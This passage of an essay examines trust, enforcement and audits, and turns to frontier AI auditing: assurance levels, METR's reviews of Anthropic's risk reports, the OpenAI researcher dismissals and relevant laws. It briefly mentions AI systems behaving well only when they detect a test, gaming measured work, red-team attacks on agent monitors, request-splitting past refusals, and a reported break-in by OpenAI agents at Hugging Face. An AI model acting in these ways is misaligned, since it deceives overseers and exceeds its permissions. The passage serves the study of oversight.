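| 90% | $1.33 | $1.37 |

When the chance of enforcement is 90%, cheating doesn't pay. At 10%, cheating pays well, but first players who expect to meet cheats refuse to deal, so people with a reputation for honesty get more business. At 50%, cheating still pays, and the law protects first players just enough that they will deal with anybody. Honest people then earn less than cheats, and Bohnet and colleagues predict that honesty will gradually die out.

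In the experiment, 154 students at Berkeley and Harvard played the game. The chance of enforcement differed between groups for the first three rounds, then was 10% (weak enforcement) for everyone for the next six. In the sessions with changing partners, second players in the early rounds honoured 86% of the contracts offered under strong enforcement, 32% under moderate and 51% under weak. After everyone switched to weak enforcement, the share rose from 41% in the fourth round to 77% in the ninth.

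The title, *More Order with Less Law*, overstates these results. Even in the last round, about half the first players refused to offer a contract, so only 26 of 69 possible contracts were offered and honoured, compared with 36 of 42 under strong enforcement.

The evidence that moderate enforcement does lasting damage is also thin. At Berkeley, a group that had begun with moderate enforcement later honoured 11 of 34 contracts, compared with 31 of 38 in a group that had only known weak enforcement. At Harvard, the group that had begun with moderate enforcement honoured the larger share, 28 of 32 compared with 36 of 55. Bohnet and colleagues' analysis of all the groups together favours their theory, but it covers only a few groups. In a later laboratory experiment, Panganiban (2015) found that people trusted more as enforcement grew stronger.

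Reputation systems may avoid some of these drawbacks. *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* reports experiments with simulated online markets in which reputation systems, unlike contract enforcement, could strengthen people's general trust and trustworthiness.

### Whether an AI system can resent a control

In Kosfeld and Falk's game, control backfires when the agent takes offence at it. There is little reason to expect an AI system that drafts prescriptions to take offence, and its developer can add a limit without telling it. But the people who work with the system might, because a log of its actions usually also records who approved them and how quickly. A control on the system can therefore easily become surveillance of the pharmacist.

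Some other effects of monitoring don't depend on hurt feelings. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite experiments in which monitoring improved the part of the work that employers measured and worsened the rest. AI systems can also focus on what is measured at the expense of the rest, or behave well only when they detect a test. Researchers could look for both behaviors by giving an agent the same tasks with and without telling it that it is monitored, and grading the parts of the work that the monitor doesn't cover.

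Moderate enforcement could cause the same problem with AI, because the problem depends on how carefully buyers choose. If hospitals could recover half their losses from a faulty product, they might stop investigating developers, and a developer that spent heavily on testing would lose business to one that didn't. But weak enforcement is a poor remedy for credence goods, because it helps honest sellers only if buyers can recognise them. The man with the irregular heartbeat can't recognise an honest developer, so strong enforcement is better for him.

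None of this shows that controls usually backfire. In Gujarat, stricter checks made auditors far more honest. A sensible clinic would limit the AI system as tightly as the risk requires and let the people who work with it help decide how the clinic monitors them.

### Whether accountability made the British less trusting

The second claim, that controls make onlookers trust less, draws heavily on O'Neill's *Trust, Trustworthiness and Audit*. O'Neill writes that Britain and other countries had spent two or three decades strengthening accountability, while polls over the same period generally showed falling trust. O'Neill found it astonishing that so few people had investigated why.

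British polls on the professions don't fit this pattern well. The polling company Ipsos has asked since 1983 whom people trust to tell the truth. Trust in doctors rose from 82% in 1983 to 90% in 2007, while targets and audits spread through the health service. Trust in civil servants more than doubled from 25% in 1983 by the late 2010s, but trust in journalists hardly changed between 1983 and 2007. Trust in the clergy, who had no league tables, fell from 85% to around 60% by the late 2010s. Trust in politicians fell from 18% to 9% in 2023.

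If accountability destroyed trust, doctors should have lost more of it than priests. These figures don't prove that accountability builds trust either, since many other things changed, including scandals in the Church and a general decline in deference. Where trust did fall, the fall may have led to stricter rules rather than resulted from them, because governments often tighten the rules after a scandal, as Congress did after Enron. The poll measures only perceived honesty, so somebody could think doctors truthful and still doubt their competence.

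O'Neill had been more cautious in the 2002 Reith Lectures, doubting that trust had fallen at all, even though people told pollsters that they trusted less. People who said they distrusted hospital consultants still wanted their operations and complained about delays. When people have alternatives, such as bottled water, their choices are better evidence of trust than what they say, but using a service is poor evidence of trust when they have no alternative.

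The more durable part of O'Neill's argument is that accountability can improve conduct without giving the public any evidence it can use to decide whom to trust. Full reports are too complex for most people. School league tables are simple, but a table that counts exam passes treats every subject as equally hard. On this view, the remedy is better evidence, not necessarily less accountability.

### The price of admitting to AI use

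Disclosing the use of AI is one of the simplest controls, and it appears to lower trust in whoever discloses it. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), the management researchers Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments in which people consistently trusted professors, managers, designers, investment funds and others less when they disclosed using AI than when they said nothing. For example, students' trust in a professor fell by about 16% when the professor disclosed using AI for grading. Trust still fell when disclosure was compulsory, and when the wording stressed that a person had checked the work. The drop was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology.

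Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use. People who use AI therefore face a choice like that of Klein and Leffler's seller. Suppose that disclosure lowers trust in a designer by 16 points and exposure lowers it by 24. The designer then does better by saying nothing unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds, so a disclosure rule that nobody enforces would mainly penalize people who honestly disclose their AI use.

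The experiments measured how much people trusted but did not vary the quality of the work, so they can't show whether the lost trust was misplaced. Students are right to trust the grading less if AI makes it worse, but if AI makes no difference, they are penalising the professor for being open about using it and rewarding colleagues who hide the same practice.

### What people say would reassure them

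People say they want more controls on AI. In 2025 the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Fewer than half were willing to trust AI systems, but about four in five said they would be more willing with safeguards such as accuracy monitoring, human oversight, adherence to international standards and independent checks.

Endorsing a safeguard in a survey takes no effort, and KPMG has a commercial interest in the result because it sells assurance. In the same survey, about two-thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy. People who want independent checks may therefore not check the output themselves.

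The survey also compared results from 17 countries with those from 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The share of people who saw AI systems as trustworthy had fallen from 63% to 56%, although far more people were using them. This fall could be an improvement if people had learned from experience where the systems fail.

### Labels, certificates and real quality

A certificate could spare people the work of evaluating an AI system. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues asked 302 people in Switzerland about trivial and serious uses of AI. A certification label made them more willing to trust and use AI in both kinds of case. But the scenarios were hypothetical and the systems did not differ in quality, so the study does not show whether labels help people judge which systems deserve trust.

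How much trust a label deserves depends on which systems the certifier rejects. Suppose half the AI systems on sale are good. A strict certifier passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, so a system with its label has a 90% chance of being good. A lenient certifier passes 90% of both, so a system with its label still has a 50% chance. If the two certifiers label equally many good systems and buyers can't tell the labels apart, a labelled system has about a 64% chance of being good as far as buyers can tell. Buyers who rely on that figure will trust the strict certifier's systems too little and the lenient one's too much.

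The economist Benjamin Edelman used test results to check whether websites that paid for early privacy seals sent spam or harmful downloads. Sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without its seal. A lenient seal is most useful to a site with something to hide, so users would have done better to ignore the seal than to take it as a good sign.

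Labels can work better when bad suppliers have to display them too. From 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County had to post a hygiene grade in the window. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores improved and that customers favoured restaurants with better grades. They also found fewer hospital admissions for food poisoning, although Daniel Ho and colleagues later attributed that fall to a salmonella outbreak that had distorted the comparison. A similar label for AI would show a grade instead of a pass, and the developer would not choose the inspector.

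An experiment could test whether an audit label improves people's decisions. Researchers would give people advice from two AI systems, one right 95% of the time and the other 75%, and pay them for correct answers. One group would see no label, another would see a label from a strict auditor, and a third would see a label from an auditor that passes every system. A label that merely raises trust would lead people to follow more of both the good and the bad advice, while one that calibrates trust would lead them to rely more on the better system and check the worse one more often.

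## Whether outsiders can audit the leading AI companies

A label helps buyers only if the auditor could have detected a bad product. This is hard at the leading AI companies because much of the relevant evidence is private. Outsiders can test a released model, but they can't see the models staff use internally, the training records, or the discussions in which managers decided a model was safe enough to release.

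In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine this private evidence and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. The lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI policy adviser who founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits but does not perform them. The proposal covers developers of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

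### Why audit the whole company

An auditor can assess a model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A developer usually has many models, and the auditor may see only the safest one while staff use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. After the audit, the developer may loosen a filter or give the model a new tool. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still help somebody who splits the request into harmless-looking pieces. A company may also protect its public service well but store its trained models carelessly, so a thief could run a stolen copy without the safeguards.

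An auditor has to look at hardware and management as well as models. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so a company that can't account for how it used its chips may have trained a model the auditor doesn't know about. Knowing who wrote an internal document, and what they stood to gain from it, helps the auditor decide how far to believe it.

The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and harms that develop as people use AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They would leave out slower changes to society, such as a general loss of skill.

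### Four levels of assurance

To tell readers how much an auditor had to take on trust, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

At **AAL-1 (limited assurance)**, a small team spends a few weeks or months on one system. The team can question several versions of the model, read the model's reasoning, and switch safety filters on and off. It also reads a few internal documents and interviews key staff, but largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. It can find a dangerous ability that standard tests reveal, or an obvious gap between a policy and the paperwork, but it would probably miss anything the company chose to hide.

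**AAL-2** provides moderate assurance. The auditor spends months examining one or more systems and the company's wider practices. It gets partial access to the models' internal workings, samples of training logs, records of computing use and interviews across several departments. It repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it studied is the one customers use. It relies mainly on evidence it gathered itself, so it can catch carelessness and selective reporting. It still assumes that its samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it.

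At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, several auditors work with the company for years. They have full access to every model, may examine any decision, and follow major training runs as they happen. They would uncover most concealment. They still have to assume that their monitoring equipment works and that at least one of them is honest and competent. A reader who expects the company to exploit every chance to cheat would therefore not rely on their report when the stakes were very high.

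At AAL-4, the very high assurance level, separate teams inspect buildings without warning, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer bounties to whistleblowers. They should detect deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs, though a completely new trick might still work. This level is modelled on the verification of arms-control treaties and could be used to check an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

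The levels differ most in value when a company has something to hide. Suppose one company in ten is concealing a dangerous system. If auditors believe whatever they are told, a company with a clean report still has a 10% chance of hiding one. If auditors would uncover 80% of these systems, a clean report lowers that chance to about 2%.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable, and thought AAL-2 could follow by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. They described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible, and guessed that both might become possible during 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the leading companies' next goal. Their very uncertain cost estimates were $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for the top two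 levels.

### Who pays the auditors, and who inspects them

The proposal draws lessons from other industries. Manufacturers will pay product-testing laboratories for certification if buyers avoid goods without it. The 2008 scandal over contaminated milk in China shows that one failure can make people distrust a whole industry for years. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes warn against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. Companies also hire specialists to break into their computers, which shows that an examiner can act like an attacker and still cooperate with the client.

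Financial auditing shows that outsiders can review highly sensitive records, but also that an auditor can easily come to depend on a large client. This danger is greater in AI because so few companies develop the most advanced systems. An auditor with five clients paying equal fees would lose a fifth of its income if it offended one and that client left.

To limit this dependence, Brundage and colleagues would standardise contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, impose a waiting period on people who move between companies and audit firms, and make auditors disclose their financial ties. But they would require somebody other than the company to pay only from AAL-3 upwards. The experiment in Gujarat is a reason to make that change sooner, since auditors there became far more honest under rules that included random assignment and payment from a central fund.

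They also want policymakers to create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, the board that inspects American financial auditors. A government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. But if it kept its inspection process as confidential as the PCAOB does, outsiders would have the same trouble telling whether it was strict.

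Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that might gain from more auditing, including the company behind AIUC-1, an insurance-backed certificate. Their interest is a good reason to keep the proposed overseer independent of the audit firms, though it doesn't refute the paper's argument.

### METR's work at Anthropic

Much of the work closest to a frontier audit has come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of a report in which it argued that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

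METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that a staff survey had too many weaknesses, including its sample size and framing, to reveal much about the overall risk.

METR next investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for data analysis. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between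 March 2024 and October 2025.

Readers cannot check much of the evidence for this conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to state whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

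The investigation also let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

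METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR also suggested that it would have been more informative to describe the acceleration as roughly two than as less than two. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, and a reader without the private version could not have known how close the figure was. METR's access to private evidence let it tell the public something useful that Anthropic's report had left out.

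### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also learn from staff, and a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely staff can talk to them. In early October 2026, newspapers reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI did not say what the information was.

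ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he had been given no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The three researchers' letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material, and he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

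The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A company may have good reason to punish someone who improperly shares secrets, even with an evaluator it invited, but it could also use a confidentiality rule to remove a critic. The researchers feared that how the company spoke about their dismissal had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. If so, future evaluators will learn less from interviews, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

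That would be a serious loss, because tips expose far more workplace frauds than external auditors do. Written access agreements could reduce the problem by specifying what staff may share and with whom. Brundage and colleagues recommend such agreements, with independent mediation of disputes. At the highest levels of assurance, they also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers.

### How 2026 practice compares with the four levels

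Outside evaluators gained closer access to the companies as the year went on. METR's *Updates* records two exercises, published in March and October, in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. A Redwood Research researcher joined the second. Both exercises found new weaknesses.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions.

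Brundage and colleagues rated only the 2025 review themselves. The other placings in the table apply their criteria to later work.

| Work | Approximate level | What keeps it from a higher level |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report | AAL-1 | It assessed the company's own argument about particular models |
| Three-week attacks on monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI | AAL-1, for one safeguard | They were short and did not cover the rest of the company |
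| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | It answered one question, and METR did not try the unreleased models |
| METR's team inside Anthropic since October | Possibly AAL-2 in time | Anthropic controls access and can redact findings |

The November assessment resembles AAL-2 in its length and its use of internal records, but even an AAL-1 auditor would normally query the model directly. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. None of this work comes close to AAL-3, where auditors could examine anything that concerned them and an oversight body would receive their full reports.

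The scale describes how much the auditor saw but doesn't account for how much the public sees. An AAL-3 auditor could be almost certain of a conclusion but publish a report so heavily redacted that the public has no way to check it.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess such risks, and the report on a new model must state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require companies to use outside evaluators, so a company could apparently comply by reporting that it used none. In 2024 the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual independent audits.

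SB 53 also protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people within the company. The law does not list outside evaluators among these recipients, so an employee who reported the same danger to a group like METR could not count on this protection.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach and likewise requires no outside audit.

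The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but the developers can do this themselves. Companies that sign the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice also promise to have independent outsiders test these models, unless a model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to enforce the rules for these models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand the access needed. Unlike METR at Anthropic, these experts would not depend on the company's consent.

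The laws also cover different risks. Brundage and colleagues find that the California and New York laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and omit harms such as emotional dependence. The European code fully covers information security, misuse and unintended behaviour, and partly covers harms such as emotional dependence.

Anthropic says that it and other companies signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A pledge may influence companies that care about their reputations, but it gives auditors no legal right of access.

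### Too few people and too little time

One objection to frontier auditing is that hardly anybody is qualified to do it. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's work to answer a single question. If each of the four kinds of risk took as long, and auditors examined five companies twice a year, the work would occupy only about 24 people full-time, but a proper AAL-2 audit would probably need much more work per risk. The auditors would have to understand AI training, computer security and biological weapons, among other things, and have no stake in the companies, where people with those skills can usually earn more.

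Money may be easier to find than experts. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, enough to pay for more than 100 AAL-1 audits at the top of the estimated price range. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could find enough experts by hiring specialists from other organisations, and that an accreditation scheme could certify people for particular kinds of work. Anthropic already uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators alongside METR.

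Another objection is that audit results go out of date. If there is a 10% chance each week that a company makes a change that overturns an auditor's conclusion, the conclusion has a 43% chance of still holding after eight weeks. METR's review of the August report appeared on 5 November but covered the models Anthropic had in mid-July.

Under the proposed remedy, auditors could study management and safety culture once or twice a year, review each major release or accident when it happens, and use software to watch for changes to filters and permissions. They would list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when any of them no longer held. This would work better than a yearly certificate, provided that the company can't hide changes from the software.

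Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about the danger of losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. On this view, outside investigators should spend less time verifying claims and more time producing evidence, as scientists do, so that developers can eventually agree on standards. This is a strong objection to treating a frontier audit like a financial one, because financial auditors have detailed rules to check accounts against. It is a weaker objection to narrow audits, such as checking whether a company ran the tests it said it ran.

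### Secrecy

Companies have some good reasons for keeping evidence secret. Details of how a safeguard works could help an attacker, and details of how AI speeds up research could help a competitor build dangerous systems sooner. Each additional organisation that holds such secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up a large amount of credit for running public AI models. In May, others tried to reach its internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near-misses.

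Auditors can reduce this risk by working at the company's offices on its machines, as the METR team at Anthropic does. That protects the evidence but doesn't help readers check the conclusion. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions to METR's November assessment as commercially necessary but accepted that they made the work harder to check.

Evidence can be shared without being published. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a shorter version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic's evidence. A second evaluator could study the same private material and say publicly whether it agreed with the first. Any of these would let experts criticise METR's reasoning, though the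 public would still have to trust the experts.

### Capture by the companies

An auditor with full access may still be reluctant to criticise. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, can lose its access whenever Anthropic chooses, and is too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were bound by the independence rules for accountants.

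METR's published work is some evidence against capture. METR found that one Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, and suggested that another could have described the acceleration more informatively. It also doesn't charge Anthropic a fee, so it avoids the most obvious pressure on Arthur Andersen and on the auditors in Gujarat. But METR needs access, which it could lose by being too harsh. The public can read METR's published criticisms but can't tell whether it softened others.

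Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisors, because they have a legal right to be there, and METR has no such right at AI companies. If governments gave accredited AI auditors a similar right of access, and an independent body assigned them to companies, the auditors would have much less reason to keep those companies happy.

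### What readers must take on METR's word

Even a fully independent auditor would have to use judgement. Bot Mutiny reports that in METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of AI tests rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. With other reasonable methods, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Someone had to decide which analysis deserved the most weight, and there is no audit standard for making that choice.

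METR's estimate of "around twice" also drew on the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Most of the team agreed with the estimate, but they said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR also acknowledged that its estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration was subjective. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

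Cotra had set a different standard six weeks before the assessment appeared. Outsiders would have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but they should be able to read the evidence and form their own view on difficult scientific questions instead of relying on the evaluators' judgement. Cotra thought METR's August report on the Hugging Face break-in came fairly close to this standard. The November assessment fell much further short because of its redactions.

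Readers of that assessment are therefore in much the same position as the man with the irregular heartbeat. They cannot weigh the evidence, so they have to consider who is advising them and what that adviser would lose by being wrong. METR depends on its reputation, since few people would read its reports if they stopped believing them. But on Klein and Leffler's account, reputation keeps an adviser careful only if mistakes are likely to be discovered. If the redacted evidence is never released, readers might never learn that METR had judged it poorly. Anthropic could give them more reason to trust METR by agreeing to publish the evidence once it is too old to help competitors.
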